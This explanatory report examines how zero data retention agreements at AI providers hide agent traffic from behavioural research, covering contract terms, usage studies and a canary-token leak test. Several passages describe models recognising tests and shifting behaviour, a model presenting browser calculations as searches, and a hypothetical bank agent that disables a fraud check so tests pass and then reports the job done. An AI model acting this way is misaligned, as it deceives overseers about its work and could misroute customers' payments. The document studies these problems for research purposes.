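# Zero data retention agreements and what they hide from the study of AI behaviour

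## What zero data retention is, and how AI behaviour is studied from real use

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement under which an AI provider does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's responses after it has answered a request. These agreements have exceptions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, still keeps content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it also keeps the results of its automated safety checks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement. Both companies approve customers individually, and the agreements mainly cover firms that use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send text to another's. Without an agreement, the provider's default retention applies. OpenAI, for example, keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse.

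Firms sign these agreements to protect confidential material. As a side effect, the agreements limit research, because much of the evidence about how models behave in ordinary use comes from stored conversations. Unobserved traffic is use whose content the provider cannot study because it has not stored the content or may not read or reuse it.

The example throughout is an invented bank that has given an AI agent write access to the code that moves its customers' payments. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running code or sending messages. Its privilege is what it may read, change or spend in the systems around it. This agent has a lot of privilege, so a bad edit could send money to the wrong place.

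### One request, from the bank to the model and back

An engineer at the bank asks the agent to fix a rounding error in cross-border transfers. The model runs on the provider's computers. A program on the bank's machines sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

1. The bank's program assembles a prompt from the bank's standing instructions, the engineer's request, some source files and a list of tools that the model may call. The bank can store all of this, and its own staff can read it, whatever it has agreed with the provider.
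2. The prompt travels to the provider. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company processes the data and its retention rules govern, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.
3. Software checks the text for signs of prohibited use. A request-level check looks at one request and its response while the provider is processing them, so it needs no lasting storage. It can lead to storage all the same. When OpenAI's scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, the company keeps the image for a person to review, even under ZDR.
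4. The model processes the prompt. To save work on the next request, the provider may hold on to intermediate results of the computation, which are arrays of numbers and not a transcript. OpenAI can keep them, encrypted, on the machine that did the processing for up to 24 hours.
5. The response goes back to the bank, in this case as a call to the file-editing tool. By default OpenAI also writes the prompt, the response and the scores from its automated checks to a log. Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns them that human moderators may read logs of this kind. Under ZDR the content stays out of the log, though Anthropic may keep an exchange that its systems have flagged for up to two years.
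6. The bank's program edits the file. Claude's command-line and text-editing tools run in the customer's environment, so the provider learns whether the edit worked only if the next request includes the result.

The cycle then repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. Unless the bank's program trims the history, each new request includes the conversation so far, so the last request of a long job contains most of that job's record. The provider's software holds all of this in memory for a few seconds, but under ZDR the provider can't go back to it afterwards. Only the bank's own records can show what the new code does to real payments the following week.

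### No storage, no human review, no training

A provider can promise not to store content, not to let its staff read it, or not to train models on it. Each promise can hold without the others. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it stores that data by default. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models ("Covered Models") for 30 days, but by default none of its employees can read them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in which content is stored in encrypted form and no human reviews it unless the law requires it.

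Suppose a researcher at the provider wants to know how often coding agents change files that nobody asked them to touch. She needs a random sample of finished jobs, but the provider can't keep one if it has promised not to store them. Software could still score each job as it runs and keep a count, but she couldn't go back to the text to check a doubtful score or to answer a question she thought of later.

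Once the researcher has a stored sample, she has to label each edit as within the request or outside it. She can't do this herself if the provider has promised no human review, meaning that its staff will not read customer content. Software can do part of the work. Clio, a system described in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, anonymises conversations automatically and extracts only general patterns. But labelling errors then become harder to find. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of nearly a million tool calls, used Claude to classify them, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved where there was none, an error that directly affects the study's measure of how closely people supervise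 agents.

Finally, she may want to turn the labelled jobs into a test for the next model. A replay test gives a new model the opening of a recorded conversation and scores what it does next. OpenAI's version sampled only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A replay test is not strictly training, since the new model need not learn anything from the conversation, so a promise only not to train might still allow it. OpenAI's promise to API customers also rules out using their data to "improve" models, which arguably covers a test whose results guide the next round of development.

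The other two promises follow from ZDR, because nobody can later read or train on text that no longer exists. ZDR therefore stops the researcher at the first step, and relaxing only the rules on reading or training would not help her.

### Why researchers want real conversations

She wants to measure a behavioural propensity, which is how often a model does something in a given setting, as distinct from whether it can. Any capable coding model can switch off a failing test, but how often it does so when a bank's engineer has asked for a rounding fix depends on the instructions, the state of the code and the tools available. Naturalistic tests try to preserve those conditions by using real tasks and conversations, or material closely based on them.

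The alternative is to invent the scenario. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that test authors cannot foresee everything users will ask for. Test authors also tend to pick prompts likely to make a model fail, so the failure rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1, repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search, and the company was not tracking that kind of failure at the time. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues more generally that some failures show up only under the full range of real use. A test author would struggle to invent, for example, an old bank's payments code, with its decades of patches and undocumented exceptions.

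Models can also tell many invented scenarios from real work. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The model was less likely to consider whether it was being tested when it wasn't asked. In tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), it reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

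It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated models' awareness of being tested and found that safety-relevant behaviour shifted, but that the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. Anthropic saw hints of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but with "only modest behavioral effects". Evaluators still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

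When a transcript shows no sign that a model recognised a test, a tester still cannot conclude that the model took the test for real work. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose parameters anyone can download, and in each they found internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary chat. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Some of the internal separation may reflect the exam-like wording of the questions rather than recognition of being watched, so the finding does not show that the models were hiding something.

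One way to check whether a developer's evaluations are realistic is to compare how often a model mentions being tested in them and in live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and treats a high rate in the evaluations as a sign that the scenarios are contrived. The check needs records of live traffic, and the provider has none on file for a customer under ZDR. Outside researchers have even less access, because AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges.

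### Misuse by a person and unwanted behaviour by the model

Two different things can go wrong with the bank's agent. The first is misuse, where a person has a harmful aim and the model carries it out. For example, a thief may steal an engineer's credentials and tell the agent to plant a back door in the transfer code. The second can happen when no person means any harm. The engineer may ask for the rounding fix, and the agent may switch off a fraud check that makes its tests fail, then report the job as done. Anthropic describes related cases of "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. One of its examples is an agent hiding a code change. The bank's agent could also exceed its instructions through carelessness, without any such motivation.

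The two problems require different evidence. Misuse often shows up as a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. To catch this, a provider needs cross-request monitoring, which is automated analysis that links many requests, sessions or accounts. This requires keeping content for some time. The aim is to find the culprit, and the provider can ignore most innocent traffic once the software has cleared it.

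A propensity is a rate, so measuring it needs a total to divide by. To find that the agent switches off a safety check in 3 jobs out of 10,000, someone has to examine a random sample of ordinary jobs, including the many in which nothing went wrong, and know what the engineer asked for in each. Flagged exchanges contain at best some of the jobs in which the agent switched off a check. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks might well miss the disabled fraud check, since the session belongs to a legitimate engineer doing legitimate work. A provider could therefore hold two years of flagged exchanges and still not know how often its model oversteps inside banks.

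### Two claims about privileged agents

The first claim, that the most privileged agents run mainly under ZDR or similar terms, has some support. Many firms in regulated industries found it difficult to use models that came with data retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The announcement introduces a system that monitors content kept in storage the customer controls. While designing it, Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers for production work, is among the firms endorsing the system. The Illinois ARDC advises lawyers that tools without ZDR may be inappropriate for sensitive personal information.

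All of this shows demand for confidentiality, but it doesn't show where the privileged agents run. Some evidence suggests that they run outside ZDR. Ready-made agent services have to store long sessions to work, and at both companies they mostly fall outside ZDR. The bank's agent qualifies because its program runs on the bank's own machines. Anthropic's study of tool calls also found agents that deployed patches to live web applications and retrieved patients' medical records, so at least some privileged work appears to be open to study. Anthropic gave no figure for the share of its traffic under ZDR when it announced its new system.

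The second claim is that the missing customers bias what is known about model behaviour. This is true only if the behaviour is more or less common in the hidden jobs than in the visible ones. Let *h* be the share of agent jobs that researchers cannot see, *r*ₒ the rate of some unwanted behaviour in the jobs they can see, and *r*ₕ the rate in the hidden ones. The true overall rate is (1 − *h*)*r*ₒ + *h r*ₕ, so reporting *r*ₒ as the overall rate gives an error of *h*(*r*ₕ − *r*ₒ). In an invented example, 40% of jobs are hidden, and the behaviour occurs in 2 per 10,000 visible jobs and 7 per 10,000 hidden ones. The true rate is then 4 per 10,000, double the visible rate.

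So the first claim is about the size of *h* among privileged agents, and the second depends on the difference between *r*ₕ and *r*ₒ. Either *r*ₕ or *r*ₒ could be larger. The bank's agent works on unusual code with broad permissions, which gives it more chances to overstep, but the bank may restrict it tightly and review every change before it goes live.

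## What the contracts and product documents promise

Even after a provider approves a business customer for ZDR, it stores some of what that customer's agents do, so signing an agreement doesn't put all of a firm's jobs into *h*, the hidden share. The table gives the ordinary ZDR terms that OpenAI had published by November 2026 and Anthropic by December 2026. Both companies also offer newer versions, Private Safety Processing at OpenAI and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at Anthropic, in which software monitors content in storage that the customer controls.

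| | OpenAI API, November 2026 | Anthropic API, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default retention | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store content for longer | No conversation content by default, except 30 days for Covered Models |
| Who can get ZDR | Customers that OpenAI approves, for a whole organisation or for single projects | Customers that arrange it with Anthropic, separately for each organisation |
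| Kept despite ZDR | Images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Prompts and responses that safety systems flag, for up to two years; results of safety checks; anything the law requires |
| Human review | Of the flagged images; also of flagged text if OpenAI withdraws ZDR on safety grounds | Can be off, in which case Anthropic refuses new batches and does not run Managed Agents sessions |
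| Agent features outside ZDR | Hosted agents, saved conversations, uploaded files, batches of requests | Managed Agents, code run on Anthropic's computers, uploaded files, batches of requests |
| Models outside ZDR | Any model that OpenAI withdraws for a particular customer, after written notice | Covered Models, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception |

### Default storage and who escapes it

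Besides its abuse-monitoring logs, OpenAI stores application state, which is the data a feature needs to work, such as the earlier turns of a saved conversation. An approved customer can choose between ZDR and a lighter control called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, features can still save application state. The Responses API, which developers use to build agents, saves it for at least 30 days by default. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores any instruction to save a response. A customer without ZDR can therefore have its conversations kept out of the abuse-monitoring logs while OpenAI still stores them for another purpose.

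Anthropic's default is less clear. Anthropic writes that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, where it keeps content for 30 days. But this statement appears in a list of commitments about individual features, and Anthropic refers customers to a separate commercial policy for its standard retention periods. In a 2025 help page, Anthropic described ZDR as distinct from its default, which implies that it then stored some content by default. If Anthropic now stores nothing from ordinary API customers on its less capable models, its researchers can see about as little of those customers' conversations as they can of conversations covered by negotiated ZDR agreements.

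Some firms are missing from OpenAI's logs for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. OpenAI lets customers choose where it stores their data. To choose any of the nine regions outside the United States, which include Japan, India and the United Kingdom, a customer first needs approval for ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or, in Europe, a related arrangement. A Japanese manufacturer may therefore be missing from the logs only because it wants its data kept in Japan. A sample of those logs would include too few such firms, whatever they use the models for.

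US medical privacy law (HIPAA) requires health-care providers to have a special contract with any company that processes patient records for them. In 2025 Anthropic offered that contract only to customers who qualified for ZDR. By December 2026 it was telling firms that handle patient records to use a separate HIPAA arrangement instead, which lets Anthropic store content, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs. Some medical traffic may therefore be stored, although the access controls could well keep researchers from seeing it. The arrangement does not cover Anthropic's hosted agents or its coding agent, Claude Code.

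A company can also have ZDR for only some of its traffic. OpenAI lets a customer turn ZDR off for one project and leave it on for the rest. At Anthropic, ZDR does not carry over when a customer opens a new organisation under the same account. Suppose the bank tests its payments agent in a project with default retention, then moves it to a ZDR project for live use. The provider's logs would then hold the test runs but no work on real payments. An outsider who saw the bank listed among the logged customers could easily conclude that researchers could study the agent's live work.

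### What can override the agreement

Both providers allow exceptions for legal obligations, and a court can change those obligations. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the following month that the order did not affect API customers using ZDR because, by its own account, it had never stored their prompts or responses. The order's requirement to keep new logs ended in September 2025.

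For a bank's lawyers, the episode is an argument for ZDR. A firm that had accepted 30 days of storage found that a lawsuit between other parties could extend the period indefinitely, and the only API content clearly protected from this was content that OpenAI had not kept. A promise of no human review or no training would not have prevented the longer storage.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer's use of a model if it gives written notice in advance. It may replace ZDR with Private Retention, which is encrypted storage without routine human review, or with Safety Retention when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can store the exchanges that its software flags as possible violations, and its staff can read them. Storage of the customer's other traffic does not change.

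Safety Retention could help OpenAI catch the thief using a stolen login at the bank. Like any store of flagged exchanges, it would not show how often unwanted behaviour occurs.

Anthropic's exclusion of Covered Models, by contrast, applies to all customers unless it expressly authorises an exception.

### Agent features that need storage

The bank's agent can run under ZDR because the bank's own program keeps the history of each job. With a hosted agent service, the provider's computers run the tools and keep the history, so that the customer can return to a session later. OpenAI keeps application state from its agents service until the customer deletes it, and keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic likewise keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents until the customer deletes them. But self-hosted Managed Agents, where the customer stores the transcripts, can run under ordinary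 ZDR.

The same division applies to individual tools. A tool that runs commands on the bank's own machine qualifies for ZDR at Anthropic. If the agent runs code in a container, a temporary workspace on Anthropic's computers, Anthropic can keep the container's data for up to 30 days. Browser control and the agent's long-term memory qualify because they run on the customer's machines, which also store the files. Batch processing, where a customer submits many requests and collects the answers later, does not qualify, and Anthropic keeps that data for 29 days. OpenAI also excludes batches, along with uploaded files and the searchable document stores that many companies build for their agents.

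Developers can use features that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block excluded features. The request may succeed, and the feature's own retention rules then apply to the data. For example, an engineer at the bank could upload a file of failed transfers to help the agent find the rounding error, and the file would remain at Anthropic until someone deleted it or it reached an expiry date set by the bank. When a hospital under Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement uses an excluded feature, however, the API normally rejects the request with an error.

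A software update can change whether an agent is eligible for ZDR. Earlier versions of Anthropic's web search tool were eligible. Versions from February 2026 onwards filter search results by running code in a container, so they are not eligible unless the developer turns the filtering off.

OpenAI also excludes its model evaluation service from zero data retention. A bank that used the service to test its agent would have to leave its test material in OpenAI's storage until the bank deleted it. The bank could still run tests through an eligible interface, but it would then have to build its own tools for recording and scoring the results.

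Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations access records of their own use. By default, it stores transcripts of local sessions with Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, for six years. It does not capture local sessions under ZDR.

A transcript stored so that a customer can resume a job is not automatically available to a researcher who wants to measure how often the agent oversteps. Anthropic says it retains only the data a feature technically needs and does not train on that data without permission.

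### Companies between the customer and the model

The bank may buy a coding agent from a software vendor instead of dealing with the model's developer. The agent then calls the model through the vendor's account. The vendor's ZDR agreement with the model provider limits what the provider stores, but it does not stop the vendor from keeping a full log of the bank's sessions, so the bank needs a separate promise from the vendor.

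The reverse can happen too. A vendor may delete its copy as soon as a job is done, while the model provider keeps the prompts for 30 days because nobody arranged ZDR. The bank's contract with the vendor could then truthfully promise that the vendor stores nothing, even though the model provider's logs would still contain the bank's code.

Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic says the company responsible for processing the data depends on the exact product.

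| Where the customer buys Claude | Company that acts as data processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon) | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

Two customers on Amazon's cloud may therefore use the same model under different companies' rules. A customer on Claude Platform on AWS asks Anthropic for ZDR, but a ZDR agreement with Anthropic is irrelevant on Bedrock. When a Bedrock customer uses a Covered Model, the content that must be retained stays in Amazon's environment. Anthropic could lack a record of that customer's agent even if the customer never asked for ZDR, so a count of Anthropic's ZDR agreements would miss some of the traffic that Anthropic's researchers cannot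 see.

The agent's tools can send data to more companies. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI treats MCP servers as third parties with their own retention policies. If the bank's agent looks up a customer through an outside identity-checking service, that service may log the query under terms that neither the bank's ZDR agreement nor the model provider controls.

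A bank can also create a record on purpose. Anthropic lets customers export traces, which are step-by-step records of what software did, to a monitoring service of their choice. That service's retention rules then apply to the exported data.

The record of one job may be split among several parties. The vendor might hold the engineer's request and the agent's edits, while the cloud company holds the text sent to the model and an outside tool holds the queries it received. In another case, the vendor might have the entire history. ZDR hides a job from the provider that agreed to it, but a vendor that logs complete sessions could still measure how often its agent exceeds instructions, if its customers allow that use. The vendor would see only its own product, so it could not easily compare its rate with that of the same model in a competitor's product.

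### Testing the promise with planted secrets

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers to see whether it has deleted their prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an indirect test by the security firm Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. His team planted "canary tokens" in about two million prompts to AI services. These are fake secrets that no legitimate system has a reason to use, so any use of one suggests that someone has read the surrounding text. The team found that three providers had been breached, that prompts had been stolen and that some services ignored ZDR settings.

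The test ran from July to November 2026. The secrets included web addresses, links to private code repositories and keys to Amazon cloud accounts. Moore's team put each one in a single request to a single provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica report. When somebody opened an address or tried a key, the researchers could tell which request had leaked it. They also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers. Comparing which secrets were later used helped them work out where on the route the leak had happened. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that they traced about 2,000 routes.

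The breaches were at companies that host models for others. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that attackers stole a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. None of the hosts knew about the breaches until Dragos told them, according to McDaniel.

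A host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, and Moore inferred that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the host's infrastructure. Attackers in that position don't need the host to store anything, so they could steal every prompt even if the host fully honoured its ZDR promise. The breaches therefore show a security failure, but not necessarily a violation of the retention terms.

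The evidence of unwanted retention comes from other parts of the test. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. Requests sent through US hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. The privacy settings evidently failed to prevent the visits. The higher share for marked requests does not show that the settings caused more visits, since marked and unmarked requests may have taken different routes.

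Software that opens links while it processes a prompt could explain a visit within seconds, but later visits are harder to explain that way. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards. Somebody must have kept at least the address. Cybernews reports that another planted link turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat. Neither case shows whether the whole prompt was stored or only the link.

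Moore's team also found resellers that could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging functions. Many of them operate behind routers, services that accept a request and pass it to one of several companies offering the same model. McDaniel reports that one router forwarded traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and that several hundred of the routes ran through a system nobody could identify. He concludes that a privacy setting binds only the first company in the chain. His employer, GitGuardian, stands to gain from that conclusion because it sells software that blocks secrets before they reach a model, but the undisclosed forwarding supports his conclusion.

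These results should not be applied to a bank with a signed agreement at OpenAI or Anthropic, because a negotiated agreement binds a named provider. A ZDR setting on a router is a request that the router is supposed to enforce on other companies, including some the customer has never heard of. Moore advises companies to run models on their own infrastructure or, failing that, to buy directly from a major provider, which suggests he considered intermediaries the greater danger. Techno-Science likewise notes that the test does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

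The leaks don't help anyone study model behaviour either. Prompts stolen in a search for passwords are not a random sample of agent jobs, and a laboratory that keeps text against a customer's wishes is unlikely to publish a study of it.

OpenRouter, which runs such a router, responded by dropping three hosts, which neither it nor Dragos has publicly named. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it also removed ZDR status from 125 endpoints (connections to particular models at particular hosts) until they pass validation. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter is adopting planted secrets to check where its requests go. Repeated checks should catch hosts that leak prompts to people who use what they find, but a host that stored every prompt and never opened a link or tried a key would still pass.

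## What studies of real use included and left out

The bank's agent would be missing from most of the large published studies of AI use, often for reasons other than its ZDR agreement. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) covered only people who used Claude through Anthropic's chat website, Claude.ai. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, covered only consumers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added business traffic, and Anthropic published a further edition in June (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's study of agent autonomy looked at tool calls, the individual actions that agents take.

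| Study | Sample | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, October 2024 | Team, Enterprise and all API customers |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Business, enterprise and education plans; the API; users who had opted out of training |
| Appel and colleagues, API chapter | 1 million API prompts with their responses, August 2025 | Customers who make up about half of API usage; traffic through other companies' clouds |
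| Anthropic, agent autonomy | 998,481 tool calls from the API, plus Claude Code sessions, late 2025 to early 2026 | Kinds of task that too few customers perform, which are missing from the published clusters |
| Anthropic, June 2026 edition | Daily samples of chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API use, spring 2026 | API traffic that does not go directly through Anthropic |

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

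Clio, Anthropic's automated system for finding general patterns in conversations, works in five steps. Most of the company's later usage studies use the same approach.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. It can give every conversation the same chance, or it can sample the model's outputs, which favours long conversations.
2. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details and to write no more than two sentences. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked in broken English how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. The summary kept the request and dropped the user's wording.
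3. Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group, along with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a title and a short description. A final check removes any description that contains private information.
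5. The larger model arranges the groups, or clusters, under broader headings. The graphics-chip question went into a cluster about developing language models, then under machine learning, and finally under a heading about explaining concepts and solving problems in many fields.

The tests of Clio mostly measured how well it identified topics. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects, and Clio reconstructed their 20 categories with 94% accuracy. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. An agent's job can run to hundreds of steps, so a two-sentence summary of the bank's rounding fix could easily omit the disabled fraud check. A researcher could use Clio to answer a different question,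 such as whether the model did anything nobody requested, but would need to test its accuracy on that question separately.

In a test of Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But the same protections hide unusual customers. Clio treats details that could identify a 15-person business as private, and it drops clusters that come from only a few accounts. If the bank were the only customer whose agent edited a certain kind of payments code, the published results would omit that work or fold it into a broad cluster about software, even if Anthropic had stored every word. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because people running a coordinated misuse campaign could otherwise work out how small to stay.

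Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of the paper because they wanted to study individual use. A few authorised staff also ran Clio on other traffic for safety work, for example after the launch of new features, but the paper does not include those results. The analysis excluded certain accounts altogether, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's safety staff may therefore have been able to study use by ordinary API customers, who are missing from the paper, but organisations with zero-retention agreements were probably missing from the safety work as well.

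Results can vary a great deal depending on which users are studied. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests to write prompts for an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, more people were testing what models would do, and one large cluster requested extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Neither pattern was as prominent on Claude.ai, where building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at just over 10% of conversations.

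Chatterji and colleagues also used automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read the messages. They found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and that only about 4% of messages concerned programming. These figures describe consumer accounts, so a bank that used OpenAI's models only through the API would not have affected them, whatever its retention terms.

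### Business traffic in the Economic Index

Appel and colleagues compared API use with Claude.ai use by matching both to O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample. Education and library tasks made up 3.6% of the API sample and 12.3% of the Claude.ai sample. Roughly a tenth of API records involved office and administrative work, and about 5% involved building or evaluating AI systems.

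The two groups also differed in how much they delegated. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API records as automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task and at most gave feedback on the result. On Claude.ai the share was about half. A study of consumers alone would have underestimated how often businesses hand over whole tasks. But the comparison is between consumers and API customers, so it doesn't show whether firms under ZDR delegate more than other firms.

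The API records came from a pool of customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's first-party API usage. Appel and colleagues do not mention ZDR in the API chapter or explain why the other half was outside the pool. They write that the analysis is consistent with Anthropic's contractual agreements, which would be an obvious reason to leave out ZDR customers, though there could be other reasons. If the missing half included every ZDR customer, ZDR covered at most about half of first-party API usage in August 2025, and perhaps much less.

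With half of the usage missing, even the 77% figure is an uncertain estimate of the automation rate for all first-party customers. As before, let *h* be the hidden share of records and *r*ₒ the rate in the visible ones. The overall rate is between (1 − *h*)*r*ₒ, if the behaviour never occurs in the hidden records, and (1 − *h*)*r*ₒ + *h*, if it always does. If exactly half of the records are hidden, the overall automation rate could be from 38.5% to 88.5%.

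For rare behaviour the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose an agent disables a safety check in 2 of every 10,000 visible jobs, and half of all jobs are hidden. The overall rate could then be as low as 1 in 10,000 or as high as slightly more than half. The upper extreme is implausible given what is generally known about how models behave, but the sample can't rule it out because it contains no information about the hidden jobs.

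These calculations also leave out customers who buy Claude through another company. Anthropic defines first-party API traffic as traffic routed directly through Anthropic, so use of Claude through Amazon Bedrock is outside the total that Appel and colleagues halved. If first-party traffic were, hypothetically, 70% of all API use of Claude, a pool covering half of first-party traffic would cover only 35% of all API use.

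Earlier editions of the Economic Index used samples from a single week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day and compared what people delegated in different products. It rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more than conversations in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For instance, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

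More capable models explain only part of this difference. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's stronger model line, much more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. Someone measuring how often Sonnet exceeds its instructions in chat would therefore see it under closer direction than it gets in Claude Code. The rate could be quite different when a user gives one instruction and returns later to a finished job.

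Consumer chat is also becoming a poorer source of evidence about coding. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March 2026 edition that coding tasks were still moving from Claude.ai to more automated work through the first-party API. Researchers with access only to consumer conversations would see less of that work, even if no customer changed its retention terms.

### Agents seen one action at a time

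Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer to the bank's case, since it sampled tool calls from thousands of API customers. Claude judged each call using the customer's standing instructions and the history up to that point. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

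These estimates depend on what was visible in the request. If the bank's engineers review every change before it goes live, the API data may contain no sign of the review. Anthropic also could not tell whether agents that ordered financial trades were using real money, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests. Claude found human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex ones.

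Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Deploying patches to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Few clusters scored high on both.

Firms may be reluctant to let an agent act freely where a mistake would be serious, or the firms that do so may be missing from the data. Anthropic's article on the study does not mention ZDR, so readers cannot tell whether the sample included customers with such agreements. Even stored traffic could be missing from the clusters, because Anthropic removed those with too few customers or too few distinct tool calls. That rule would remove, for example, an agent that moves money inside one bank's private system.

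The study also sampled individual tool calls rather than whole jobs, so a bank couldn't use it to work out how many of its jobs would include an irreversible action. If every job had 100 calls and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible, the share of jobs with an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if a few jobs consisted entirely of such calls, to 80%, if no job had more than one. Sampling by call also overrepresents long jobs, since a job with 200 calls has 100 times as many chances to enter the sample as a job with two.

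### Why stored requests are hard to join into sessions

To count jobs, a researcher has to know which requests belong together. Anthropic writes that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. The bank's program sends the conversation history with each request, but it does not have to label request 57 as part of the same job as request 56.

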